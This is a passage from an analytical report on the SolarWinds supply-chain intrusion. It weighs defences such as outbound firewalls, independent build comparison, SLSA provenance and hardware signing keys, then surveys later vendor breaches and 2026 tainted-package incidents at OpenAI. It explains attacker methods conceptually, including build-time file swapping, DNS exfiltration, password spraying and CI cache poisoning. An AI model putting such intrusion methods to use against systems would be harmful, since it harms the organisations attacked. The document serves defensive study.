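A firewall that kept Orion servers from contacting the internet would have made SUNBURST almost useless. SolarWinds could also have caught the backdoor before shipping it, by building Orion a second time on a clean server and comparing the two builds. Neither defence depends on recognising the malware. But a prepared attacker could have found ways around both, and neither would have protected the victims whose networks the hackers entered without using Orion.

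### Blocking Orion's outbound traffic

SUNBURST had to contact the hackers' servers to receive commands. Egress control limits what a computer may send, how much, and to where. In its strictest form, a firewall blocks all outbound traffic except to destinations an administrator has approved. EINSTEIN could not flag the hackers' domain until somebody identified it as malicious, but a strict firewall would have blocked traffic to it because nobody had approved it. The firewall's log would also have recorded the attempts, which might have led somebody to ask why Orion was trying to connect to an unfamiliar address.

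Senator Wyden asked CISA whether blocking outgoing connections would have worked. In its June 2021 letter defending EINSTEIN, CISA agreed that a firewall blocking all such connections "would have neutralized the malware". It had seen victims, which it did not name, whose firewalls blocked SUNBURST's attempts to connect, and the hackers got no further there. Wyden named one protected agency, the IRS, at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). The IRS had told him that its Orion server had no internet connection.

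These cases are weak evidence on their own. By SolarWinds' estimate, the hackers went beyond the tainted update at fewer than 100 of the nearly 18,000 customers that received it, so most customers without such a firewall escaped further intrusion too. The way SUNBURST worked is stronger evidence, because the hackers could not send it detailed commands or use it to install Cobalt Strike if it could not connect to their second server.

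Blocking Orion's access to the internet would have been a modest inconvenience for most customers. Ramakrishna told the senators that Orion did not need the internet to monitor a customer's own systems. Administrators would have had to download updates on another machine and copy them across, and customers who used Orion to monitor cloud services would have needed some exceptions. Removing the hackers after an intrusion was much more disruptive, because agencies that followed CISA's (2021) guidance had to disconnect their networks from the internet for three to five days.

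CISA still had doubts about applying the measure widely. It told Wyden that blocking outbound traffic would not work against every kind of intrusion and might not suit some agencies' operations. It also thought it impractical to dictate firewall settings to agencies with different needs. These are good reasons not to impose one rule on every government server, but they are less persuasive for network management servers, which rarely need to connect to outside systems. CISA itself had advised organisations rebuilding Orion to block all its traffic beyond the part of the network used to manage devices.

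Kevin Mandia was more sceptical. He told the senators that FireEye ran more than 600 mock attacks a year and that a firewall had never stopped one. He called the strict approach sound in theory but "operationally cumbersome". George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, said firewalls helped but were insufficient. Their experience is good evidence that a firewall will not keep skilled intruders out of a whole organisation, where thousands of employees need the web. Wyden's main point was the narrower one that a server that does not need the internet should not be able to reach it.

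An Orion server whose direct internet access is blocked by a firewall may still send name lookups to the organisation's own DNS server, which forwards them outside. SUNBURST put the victim's name in those lookups, so the hackers could still have learned whose network they had reached. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told agencies to send all lookups through their own DNS servers, which makes lookups easier to monitor but does not stop the forwarding. To prevent it, an organisation has to set its DNS server to refuse Orion's lookups of unapproved outside names.

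If the hackers had expected strict firewalls, they could have designed SUNBURST to do more through DNS. A domain name can hold only about 250 characters, so sending a megabyte of email would take at least 4,000 lookups, and somebody might notice. But a stolen password would fit in a single lookup, and the hackers could then have tried it on Office 365 from elsewhere. They might also have exploited a firewall exception for SolarWinds' own website, since they were already inside the company's network. Or they could have programmed the backdoor to use Orion's passwords to reach another machine with internet access, though they could not have controlled it remotely until it got there.

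### Comparing two builds

Much standard security advice fails against an attack on the build server, as David Wheeler pointed out in the Linux Foundation's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (2021). Experts tell customers to install only signed software and keep it up to date, but the tainted Orion updates were both signed and current. Wheeler knew of only one strong countermeasure, verified reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if the same source code and build process always produce a bit-for-bit identical program. Independent organisations can then repeat the build and check that the result matches the program the vendor shipped.

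Suppose a vendor builds a small program on two servers, A and B, from three source files called Login, Reports and Inventory. An intruder has installed a tool like SUNSPOT on server A.

1. Both servers copy the same three genuine files from the repository.
2. On server A, the tool replaces Inventory with a tampered version just before compiling begins. Server B compiles the genuine file.
3. The tool puts the genuine file back, so the source files on the two servers are identical again.
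4. The vendor compares the hashes of the two finished programs. Server A's program has the hash 7c1e and server B's has a94f, so the vendor signs neither until it has found out why. (Real hashes are much longer.)

The intruder can restore the source file, but the finished program still contains the backdoor, so its hash is different. The next table shows when the comparison works and when it fails.

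| What happened | Hash from A | Hash from B | What the vendor concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | a94f | a94f | Safe to sign, correctly |
| Intruder swaps the file on A only | 7c1e | a94f | Something is wrong, correctly |
| Intruder makes the same swap on both | 7c1e | 7c1e | Safe to sign, wrongly |
| Intruder changes the file in the repository | 7c1e | 7c1e | Safe to sign, wrongly |
| No tampering, but each server writes the time into the program | 52d0 | e813 | Something is wrong, wrongly |

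The two servers therefore need to be as independent as possible. The SEC says the hackers used administrator accounts at SolarWinds. If those accounts had also given them access to the second server, they could have installed SUNSPOT there too. A tampered compiler or outside library used by both servers would also defeat the comparison.

False alarms are the main practical drawback. If every pair of builds differs for innocent reasons, engineers will soon stop investigating the differences. *AROMA+* (2026) puts reproducibility at about 90% for Debian and Linux, but describes it as still at an early stage for Maven, a large public collection of Java packages. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) reports that some variation is deliberate, because unpredictability can be a security feature.

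Python packages, which AI developers use heavily, are even harder to rebuild exactly. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, White and colleagues, 2026) started with 12,180 popular releases and excluded 1,731 that contained precompiled parts, which are usually difficult to reproduce. Two automatic tools rebuilt 68% and 57% of the rest, but only 15% and 19% of those rebuilds exactly matched the published packages. The researchers then tried a looser comparison that ignores differences they consider harmless. Among rebuilds that used the same source code as the original, it accepted 60% of one tool's and 79% of the other's. Looser matching makes the check practical for many more packages, but an attacker who knows the rules could try to hide a change among the differences it ignores.

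SolarWinds would have had an easier task than these researchers. One of the tools failed most often because it could not find a package's source repository. A vendor knows where its code is and which settings it used, and it can change its build process to remove timestamps and other random differences. It would still have to pay for extra servers and engineers' time.

Customers would benefit more if outsiders did the checking. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducible builds do nothing for users until independent verifiers repeat them and somebody acts on a mismatch. It found very few such verifiers. Checking Orion is harder because its source code is secret. Wheeler suggested that vendors could show their code to a few trusted rebuilders, much as companies open their accounts to auditors.

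### Recording how a program was built

Build provenance is a signed record of the source code and build process that produced a program. It helps customers detect programs built from unofficial code, but on its own it would not have exposed SUNBURST. SolarWinds' build server started from the official source code, and a record of that would have been accurate, but the hackers changed a source file after the build began.

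The industry guidelines called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) cover this problem. Their *Threats & mitigations* describes an attacker who runs a malicious job on a build server, waits for another build to begin and swaps its source files. The provenance for the second build still names the genuine files. SLSA recommends isolating each build in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can create and delete on demand. For a related attack, it recommends starting every build from a clean copy of the system.

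SolarWinds could have seriously hindered SUNSPOT by building Orion on a new machine each time and deleting that machine afterward. SUNSPOT started whenever the build server did and waited for the next Orion build, so deleting the machine would have deleted SUNSPOT too. The hackers would then have had to tamper with the master copy SolarWinds used to make new machines, or with the system that created them. Both are harder to compromise if the vendor guards them well, and a single master copy is easier to inspect than a server that has been running for months.

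SLSA lists SolarWinds among the attacks it could have prevented. Its more cautious claim, that the higher levels make it "more difficult" for an attacker to forge provenance and keep a foothold in the build system, is easier to defend. Customers of a company like SolarWinds have no public source code to check, so they have to rely on claims from the vendor or an outside auditor.

### SolarWinds' rebuilt process

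SolarWinds adopted most of these ideas after the intrusion. In February 2021, Ramakrishna told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the company was using three parallel build systems, each accessible to different people, and comparing their output. In June 2022, the company announced the finished design, which it said had taken about a year of accelerated work.

SolarWinds says in *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* that it creates build machines on demand and destroys them after each task. It has changed how it compiles all its products so that the same source code gives the same result. A standard environment signs a record of every build step and stores it in a database designed to prevent later changes. A validation environment, which has no internet access and which only a few staff can access, then runs the same build jobs. A security environment scans the product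 before release.

If this works as described, it would have defeated SUNSPOT in at least two ways. SolarWinds would have deleted the tool along with the build machine, and a clean validation build would not have matched the tampered one. An intruder would now have to compromise separate environments at the same time and make identical changes in each. Ramakrishna spoke of comparing three builds, but the later description says the security environment is used for scanning, so the intruder may have to alter only two. This account comes from SolarWinds itself, and customers cannot easily check it.

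A prepared attacker would probably look for another way to get the code shipped. They could steal a developer's account and put the backdoor in the official source code, which every build would then include. SLSA recommends having a second person review every change, which would make discovery more likely, though a careful attacker can make malicious code look like an ordinary mistake. The attacker could also target a different vendor. Mandia told the senators that the hackers had probably started with a list of five to ten companies that could get them into their targets. This was a guess, but if he was right, a secure build process at SolarWinds might only have led them to attack another company on the list.

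### Giving Orion less access

CISA advised organisations rebuilding Orion to give its accounts only the access they needed, and not to give Orion servers on their own premises any cloud accounts. This would limit what an intruder could do with the passwords Orion held. If Orion had had less access from the start, the hackers would have had to steal more credentials before they reached anyone's email.

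Limiting Orion's permissions mainly takes administrators' time, because they have to work out which tasks require it to change a device's settings and which only require it to read them. If they grant too few permissions, parts of Orion may stop working. Dividing the internal network into separate parts also limits where an intruder can go, but takes similar effort. CISA had long recommended that agencies do this, though it told Wyden it had no data on how many had.

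These limits would have slowed the SVR's hackers more than stopped them. Mandia compared a network to a hotel in which most intruders take the master key. He said this group got the key to room 404, then the key to room 407. Hackers who already work this way can manage without a master key, but each extra theft gives defenders another chance to notice.

Brad Smith claimed that five precautions, including limits on access and up-to-date antivirus software such as Microsoft's Windows Defender, would have prevented almost all the damage. But Mandia testified that SUNBURST could shut down nearly 50 security products, including Windows Defender. Antivirus software would therefore have been a weak defence on the Orion server, though it might still have helped on other machines.

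### Keeping signing keys in hardware

To stop hackers copying the key that signs its login tokens, an organisation can keep it in a hardware security module, a device that signs data internally and is designed never to release the key. A hacker who took over the login server could still use the device to sign false tokens, but could not take the key and forge tokens elsewhere for months. The forging would stop once the organisation removed the hacker from its network.

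The organisation has to buy the devices and keep a backup, because nobody can log in through the server if its only copy of the key is lost. Smith also advised customers to move their login systems to the cloud, which removes the local signing key. Those customers then depend on the cloud company to protect its own keys.

Either change would have helped in only a minority of cases, since Microsoft found forged tokens in 15% of the cases it identified. The hackers could have switched to stolen passwords and credentials they had added to applications, which they were already using elsewhere. Smith said they were especially successful where customers had not stored credentials in hardware or in the cloud, so hardware protection for administrators' logins might have helped more victims than protecting the signing key.

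Organisations can also look for forged tokens without buying anything new. CISA advised them to compare the tokens their cloud services accept with the login server's records, because a token forged elsewhere has no matching entry. It also suggested looking for tokens that stay valid for unusually long periods, such as 24 hours when most organisations allow one hour. An attacker who knows this can easily copy the normal duration, but would find it harder to fake an entry in the login server's records.

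### Waiting before installing updates

Some organisations wait before installing an update, hoping someone else will find any problem first. To avoid SUNBURST this way, they would have had to wait about nine months, from March to December 2020. A customer that waited 30 days would have installed the first tainted release in April, and one that waited 90 days would have installed it in June. Even one that waited six months would have installed it in September, before anyone had discovered the backdoor.

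A customer that installed every update three months late would have received both the backdoor and the clean versions that followed it three months late. With luck, it might have benefited if the hackers had already chosen enough victims by then.

While it delayed updates, the customer would have been exposed to every flaw they fixed. Wheeler wrote in 2021 that most attacks exploited accidental flaws in software, which means that delaying updates as a general policy would add more risk than it removed.

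Installing urgent fixes immediately and delaying only new features would not have worked here, because CISA's list of tainted versions includes two hotfixes, small releases that vendors use to fix problems quickly. An attacker can also make a backdoor stay dormant longer than customers usually wait to install an update. SUNBURST's dormant period would have outlasted a week of testing.

A short wait before installing a new release helps only if somebody examines the software in the meantime. Waiting therefore makes more sense for open-source packages, because anyone can inspect a new release and some researchers routinely do. Almost nobody outside SolarWinds was analyzing Orion's code until FireEye had a reason to.

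### Attack steps against defences

The table below shows how well each defence would have worked against the operation as the hackers carried it out in 2020. It assumes that the two build servers were independent and that the firewall made no exceptions for Orion. A dash means little or no effect.

| Attack step | Clean build machines | Build comparison | Delayed updates | Blocking outbound traffic | Less access for Orion | Signing key in hardware |
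|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep SUNSPOT on the build server | Stops | – | – | – | – | – |
| Get the altered program signed and shipped | – | Stops | – | – | – | – |
| Get customers to install it | – | – | Postpones | – | – | – |
| Identify victims through DNS lookups | – | – | – | Stops only if it covers DNS | – | – |
| Send detailed commands to the backdoor | – | – | – | Stops | – | – |
| Spread from Orion to the rest of the network | – | – | – | – | Slows | – |
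| Forge login tokens | – | – | – | – | Slows | Limits to the time hackers control the login server |
| Read email with other stolen credentials | – | – | – | – | Slows | – |

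## Are software vendors and their customers better protected now?

Protection has improved, but unevenly. In January 2024, Microsoft discovered the SVR in its email after about seven weeks, whereas SolarWinds had failed to notice the same agency for 23 months. But other hackers then spent about 20 months inside F5, a large supplier of networking products to the US government. The government has also withdrawn its main rule on how suppliers must develop software. This affects AI labs because they buy from many of the same vendors.

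### Executive Order 14028 and supplier attestation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, five months after FireEye's discovery. It required agencies to adopt multi-factor authentication, encrypt their data and keep better logs, and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish guidance for software suppliers. The guidance had to cover "administratively separate build environments", so that an intruder with one set of stolen administrator accounts could not use them to reach the machines that build the product. If the SEC's account of the intrusion is right, SolarWinds had lacked that separation.

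The order could not make private companies follow NIST's guidance, but agencies could refuse to buy from those that did not. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets many of the rules for agencies, issued memorandum M-22-18. It required agencies to obtain a signed statement that a company followed secure development practices before using the company's software. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the standard form for these statements as a response to SolarWinds and smaller attacks. Agencies across the government began using the form in 2024, according to Morrison Foerster (2026).

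The form relied on the supplier's own word. SolarWinds did not know about SUNSPOT in the spring of 2020, so an honest executive could have signed the form while the build server was inserting the backdoor. The form was useful mainly because a senior person had to ask whether the company separated its build servers and restricted logins. That person had a reason to check, because knowingly lying to the government is a crime.

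### What the government withdrew

In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden signed another order, 14144, to make attestations harder to fake. Suppliers would have had to send CISA evidence for their statements, and CISA would have checked a sample. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025 but kept other parts of the order, including work on updating NIST's guidance.

OMB then dropped the original requirement on 23 January 2026. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) rescinded M-22-18 and its companion memorandum, calling the process "unproven and burdensome". Vought, OMB's director, argued that the process had put paperwork ahead of real investment in security and ignored the threat from insecure hardware.

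The following rules now apply:

- Agencies must keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware.
- They must write their own policies for checking that products are secure, according to the risks they face.
- They may still ask suppliers for the attestation form, but they don't have to.
- They may write contracts that entitle them to a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a program.

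Vought's memorandum did not revoke Executive Order 14028 or the separate rule on logging. An up-to-date inventory would have helped the FAA count its SolarWinds servers after the 2020 intrusion.

Vought was right that the form was unproven, but it had been in general use for less than two years, too short a time to show whether it prevented intrusions. Agencies with skilled staff could now demand something better, such as proof that a supplier compares independent builds, while agencies without such staff may ask for less than before. Morrison Foerster expects the "ad hoc approach" to create more uncertainty for government suppliers. A supplier facing different demands from each agency may also have less reason to rebuild its whole development process for any one of them.

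### The federal logging rule

In August 2021 OMB told agencies which events to log and how long to keep the records. For most kinds of log, an agency must keep 12 months ready to search and another 18 months in an archive. An agency that had followed this rule in December 2020 could have searched back to December 2019, before SolarWinds shipped SUNBURST, and its archive would have gone back to mid-2018. Many agencies at the time had logs for 180 days or fewer.

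The rule sorts agencies into four tiers, from "not effective" to "advanced", and gave them until August 2023 to reach the top tier. GAO found that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had missed that deadline, and 17 of those were still in the bottom tier. Agencies told GAO that they lacked staff and had run into technical problems.

These results are worse than the headline figure suggests, because most of the agencies that missed the top tier had not reached the first step either. An agency in the bottom tier may still keep plenty of useful logs, because agencies reach a tier only by meeting all of its requirements. The figures are also more than three years old, and some agencies have probably moved up since.

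Logs help only if somebody examines them. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two recent tests in which CISA staff posed as intruders. They gained control of the whole Windows network at both organisations, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two tests are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a critical infrastructure operator can still miss an entire intrusion.

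Hackers also still break into federal agencies. In August 2026, US authorities disrupted a China-backed operation that had used compromised internet-connected devices against agencies and important industries for years, according to *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that officials suspect Chinese hackers of using an AI-powered framework called ARTEX in recent intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

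### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

The SEC tried to improve vendors' security from another direction, by punishing a company for what it told investors. Its 2023 lawsuit was the agency's first formal action against a chief information security officer, according to Alston & Bird (2025). The SEC made four main claims against SolarWinds, and accused Brown, its head of security, of taking part in the deception:

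- *The Security Statement.* SolarWinds' website said that the company used strong passwords, controlled access carefully and followed a secure development process. The SEC said that Brown and others knew this was untrue.
- *Warnings to investors.* The company described cyberattacks as a general risk, although its staff knew of specific weaknesses. Its first filings about SUNBURST also left out the earlier reports from customers.
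- *Accounting controls.* US law requires listed companies to control access to their assets. The SEC argued that source code was an asset and that poor cybersecurity therefore broke this law.
- *Disclosure controls.* The SEC said that SolarWinds' low severity scores kept the customers' reports from the executives who decide what to tell investors.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed all of these except the claim about the Security Statement. He held that the accounting law covered financial controls, such as those that keep a company's books accurate, and not cybersecurity in general. He also rejected the challenge to the company's filings about SUNBURST, which he said relied on "hindsight and speculation". SolarWinds had made those filings within days of learning about the backdoor, when it knew little about the damage. He found that an error in scoring two incidents did not prove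 that the company's system for escalating them was inadequate.

The surviving claim was still serious. If the SEC had proved it, the case would have established that a company can commit fraud through a security page written mainly for customers, because investors read it too.

The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods (2025). In November they agreed to dismiss the case instead. Freshfields found this striking because the SEC had still said earlier in the Trump administration that it would go to trial. The SEC's new enforcement director, Margaret Ryan, signed the dismissal herself. SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to seek their legal fees. The SEC added that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases, so it has not ruled out suing similar companies.

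### Do such cases improve disclosure?

Supporters of lawsuits like this one can argue that, without the SEC's power to demand internal records, the public might never have learned that a SolarWinds employee admitted lying to a customer. A credible threat of such a case also gives executives a reason to make sure their security claims are true.

According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, industry leaders feared that the SEC would "weaponize" honest risk assessments and that security chiefs would stop documenting weaknesses in internal records. The engineer who warned SolarWinds' managers about the VPN in 2018 did what a good employee should do, and his warning became evidence against the company. If staff respond by raising such problems only in conversation, managers will forget them more easily and investigators will have more trouble tracing them.

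I find the case for the surviving claim more persuasive than the case for the others. Under that claim, SolarWinds faced liability for allegedly telling the public that its weaknesses did not exist, not for having them or writing them down. A company can avoid this liability and still record its weaknesses internally. Unfortunately, it can also do so by making its public statements vaguer instead of improving its security, so even a successful case might have left customers with less information.

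Software vendors still face the threat of legal action, even though the SEC's case is over. Investors are suing F5 over its statements about security, according to Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. Since December 2023, SEC rules have required most listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The Justice Department can allow a delay to protect national security or public safety.

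F5 used that exception. It learned of its intrusion on 9 August 2025 and disclosed it on 15 October, 67 days later. SolarWinds had made its first filing two days after FireEye's warning. F5 had a reason to wait, because the hackers had stolen details of flaws it had not yet fixed. It released fixes for more than 40 flaws on the day of the announcement. But The Stack pointed out that F5 did not say when the hackers had first got in. Customers needed that date to decide how far back to search their own logs.

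### The SVR's return to Microsoft

In late November 2023, the SVR broke into Microsoft through an account that lacked multi-factor authentication and tight limits on access, two precautions Smith had urged in 2021.

The account belonged to an old test environment. According to guidance for responders from Microsoft (2024), the intrusion worked in this way:

1. The hackers used password spraying, but only on a small number of accounts. They made few attempts on each and routed them through home internet connections, so that the logins would not look like one attacker's work.
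2. They guessed the password of the test account, which did not require a second factor.
3. From there they took over an old test application that had privileged access to Microsoft's real corporate systems.
4. They created new applications of their own and used the old one to give them permission to read mailboxes.
5. They logged in as those applications and copied email.

The last two steps closely resemble the methods the SVR used in 2020, which Microsoft had investigated and advised customers on how to prevent. Microsoft evidently knew how to protect the test account, and said its current policies would have required a second factor on a new account. But nobody had removed the old account or applied those policies to it.

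Microsoft's security team detected the hackers on 12 January 2024 and disclosed the attack a week later. Microsoft (2024) said the hackers had read a very small percentage of its corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. They first looked for information about themselves, as they may also have done at SolarWinds.

Microsoft's investigators found the activity in the email system's audit logs, helped by their knowledge of the group. The company had made those logs available to more customers in 2023, one of the clearer improvements since SolarWinds. An organisation that could not see in 2020 which applications were reading its email may now be able to.

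The intrusion's effects continued despite early detection. In January, Microsoft had found no evidence that the hackers had reached source code, but in March, Microsoft (2024) reported that they had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. The hackers were also trying to use passwords and other secrets that customers had emailed to Microsoft. In February, they had increased some of their password guessing as much as tenfold. Microsoft found no evidence that they had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

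The correspondence the hackers had stolen gave them a way to attack Microsoft's customers without tampering with any product. In April 2024 CISA ordered federal agencies to examine that correspondence and replace any credentials it exposed.

### The theft of F5's source code

F5's main product, BIG-IP, directs traffic to an organisation's servers and protects its applications. Like Orion, it has a powerful position inside customers' networks. F5's customers include 85% of the Fortune 500. In October 2025 the company disclosed that state hackers had gained "long-term, persistent access" to its systems. They had taken some of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws F5 was still working to fix.

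Most of what we know about how hackers got into F5 comes from unnamed people whom the company had briefed. They told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Claims Journal (2025), that Chinese state-backed hackers broke in during late 2023. The sources said the hackers exploited F5's own software, which its staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, against the advice F5 gives its customers. A Chinese official called the accusation groundless.

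If that date is right, the hackers stayed for about 20 months. One of Bloomberg's sources said that they went virtually silent for more than a year, a tactic for waiting until companies delete their logs, which some do after about that long. SecurityWeek reported that F5 told customers the hackers had been there for at least 12 months. The 30 months of logs required by the federal rule would cover either period, but F5 did not have to follow the rule because it is not an agency. F5 has said that it learned of the intrusion in August 2025, but not whether its own staff or an outsider found it.

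The hackers altered SolarWinds' build system, but F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, said in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that F5 had found no sign that anyone had altered its source code or build systems. Two outside security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, reviewed that conclusion and agreed. Burger admitted that F5's defences had been "uneven". We cannot tell whether F5's build systems were too well protected to alter or the hackers did not try.

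The attackers who broke into F5 may not have needed to alter its software. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Mandiant, now part of Google, has linked the malware reportedly used at F5 to a group that steals source code from technology companies, searches it for flaws and then breaks into the companies' customers. Comparing two builds would not detect this kind of attack, because it leaves the vendor's product unchanged. Updating quickly is a better defence, provided the vendor also finds the flaw. CISA gave agencies one week to identify and update their F5 products.

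### Hijacked updates in 2025 and 2026

Other hackers still reach victims through trusted updates, but usually by easier methods than the SVR used on Orion. From June 2025, attackers redirected some users of Notepad++, a popular free text editor, to a server that offered malware instead of an update. They had compromised the company that hosted the editor's website. WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), an advisory from Western Australia's government, cites research attributing the attack to the Chinese group Lotus Blossom.

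The Notepad++ hackers chose their victims carefully, as the SVR had. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* reports that in early December an outside researcher, Kevin Beaumont, said he knew of three organisations with intrusions that began through Notepad++. The attackers kept some access until November or December.

The SVR's hacking group appears to have tried something similar in 2026. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) describes an attack on Plerdy, a Ukrainian service that websites use to study their visitors. From 27 August to 3 September, hackers added malicious code to a script that those websites load. The code profiled each visitor's phone and tried to break into it through flaws that the makers had already fixed, so up-to-date phones were much safer. The French security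 firm Sekoia found the wider campaign in mid-October, about seven weeks after the tampering began. Nobody has published how the hackers got into Plerdy.

The closest recent parallel to SUNSPOT is an attack on AOMEI, which makes a backup tool for Windows, though it may not have been the work of a state. Between April and July 2026, unknown hackers repeatedly altered files on the company's update servers. According to Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026), each change lasted only five to ten minutes before the hackers restored the genuine files. Anyone who inspected the servers later would have found nothing wrong, much as a SolarWinds engineer would have after a build.

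AOMEI's response also resembles SolarWinds'. The security firm ManageEngine detected the malware at a customer on 28 May and warned AOMEI in June. ManageEngine said AOMEI first blamed someone intercepting its updates on the way to customers (Martin and Greig, 2026, *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*). The hackers struck at least twice more. AOMEI found traces of them only after ManageEngine supplied the exact time of one of the changes.

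Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram (2026) found in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* that AOMEI's backup program did not check the authenticity of the configuration files that specified what to download, so the hackers did not have to subvert a build server or a signing process. SolarWinds signed its updates in 2020, so AOMEI's customers in 2026 were less protected on this point than Orion's customers had been.

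### The later intrusions compared with SolarWinds

| Vendor | Attacker | Route in | Time until discovery | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | SVR | Never established | About 23 months | A customer, FireEye |
| Microsoft, 2023–2024 | SVR | Guessed password on an old test account | About 7 weeks | Microsoft |
| F5, 2023–2025 | Chinese state hackers, reportedly | F5's own exposed software, reportedly | About 20 months, reportedly | Not disclosed |
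| Notepad++, 2025 | Probably a Chinese state group | Hosting provider | About 6 months | An outside researcher raised the alarm |
| Plerdy, 2026 | Linked to the SVR's group | Not disclosed | About 7 weeks | An outside firm, Sekoia |
| AOMEI, 2026 | Unknown | Not established | Up to 2 months | An outside firm, ManageEngine |

The later times are all shorter than SolarWinds', but they don't prove that detection has improved. The table can't include an intrusion that began in 2024 and is still undetected, so it may be missing the longest recent ones. Hackers who send malware to customers also risk discovery at every customer, not just at the vendor. That may be why the F5 intrusion, in which hackers quietly copied source code, lasted so much longer than the three hijacked updates.

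Microsoft is the only vendor in the table known to have caught the intruders itself. It is also one of the world's largest security companies and had spent years studying this group. A smaller supplier, or one facing an unfamiliar attacker, is unlikely to do as well, so its customers still have to watch what its software does on their networks.

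## Has third-party software already let outsiders into frontier labs?

In 2026 outsiders used third-party software to get into OpenAI's source code repositories twice and Anthropic's business systems once. Nobody has disclosed a case in which outsiders reached model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. The known intruders were mostly either criminals looking for passwords or researchers who reported what they had done. Their successes are good evidence that there are many ways into a lab's systems, but weaker evidence of how a lab would cope with a patient intelligence service.

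### Two tainted packages at OpenAI

Programmers build most software partly from packages, ready-made code that they download from public repositories. Packages usually depend on other packages, which the computer downloads automatically. A lab can therefore run a stranger's new code within minutes of its release, even if nobody at the lab chose it.

On 31 March 2026, hackers took over the account of a maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to exchange data with websites. They published two versions containing malware that gave them remote access to infected computers. Google linked the attack to a North Korean group that mainly steals money. An automated workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions during the roughly three hours they were online.

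That workflow signed OpenAI's Mac apps, so it had access to the company's code-signing certificate. OpenAI said in April that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, judging by the order in which the workflow's steps ran, but replaced it anyway. The company found no evidence that anyone had altered its software or reached user data. It blamed a misconfiguration that let the workflow pick up new code as soon as someone published it.

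Malware therefore ran briefly in much the same position as SUNSPOT, inside the process that produces a vendor's signed software. There is no sign that the hackers knew this. The SVR had spent months studying how SolarWinds built Orion, whereas the Axios hackers sent the same malware to everyone who installed the package. An intruder who had prepared for OpenAI's workflow might have tried to change the app.

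Six weeks later, hackers tainted packages from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools, in a wider campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud, which security firms attributed to a criminal group called TeamPCP. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware infected two employees' devices, used their access to enter some of the company's internal source code repositories, and sent out what OpenAI calls "limited credential material". OpenAI said the malware took no other information or code, and that the company had found no evidence of harm to user data, production systems or intellectual property. OpenAI published this account on 13 May, two days after the tainted packages appeared, but did not say how long the malware had run before anyone noticed.

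The repositories contained the signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android apps. Someone who stole them could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. On a Mac, the malware would also need notarisation, a separate approval from Apple. OpenAI arranged to block new approvals that used the old certificate, and it checked past approvals and found no unfamiliar ones.

OpenAI still waited until 12 June to revoke the Mac certificate. Revoking it immediately might have made Macs refuse to install or open the genuine apps, so the company gave users 30 days to update. This was a reasonable compromise, but it shows how awkward a signing certificate is to replace once a thief may have it. Keeping the signing keys out of the repositories would have been better, for example by storing them in the kind of hardware that login servers can use.

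OpenAI said that after the Axios incident it sped up work on several defences against tainted packages, including a setting that refuses any package released too recently. It was introducing them in stages, and the two employees' devices involved in the second incident did not have the new settings yet. OpenAI said the settings would have stopped the download.

### How the TanStack packages got valid provenance

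Another of OpenAI's new defences checked packages' build provenance, the signed record of how they were made. That check would probably have approved the tainted TanStack packages, because their provenance was genuine. TanStack's maintainers explained afterwards how the hackers had managed this:

1. The hackers made their own copy of TanStack's code and proposed a change to the original, as anybody can with an open-source project.
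2. One of TanStack's automated workflows ran code from the proposed change in order to test it. The hackers' code planted altered files in a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time.
3. TanStack's release workflow used the same cache. The next time it ran, it loaded the altered files, and the hackers' code ran with it.
4. That code took the temporary credential that the release workflow used to publish packages.
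5. The hackers used the credential to publish their own versions. The provenance showed, correctly, that these came from TanStack's repository and its official release workflow.

The hackers exploited the cache, which let an untrusted test affect a trusted release, although the provenance rules of the time treated the two as separate. They did not need to steal a maintainer's password or forge a signature. As with Orion, the record was accurate even though the software was malicious.

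An outside researcher noticed the tainted packages within half an hour, so a rule against installing anything less than a day old would have kept them out. Waiting would have worked better than checking in this case, though it would not have stopped SUNBURST.

### From OpenAI's public forum to its source code

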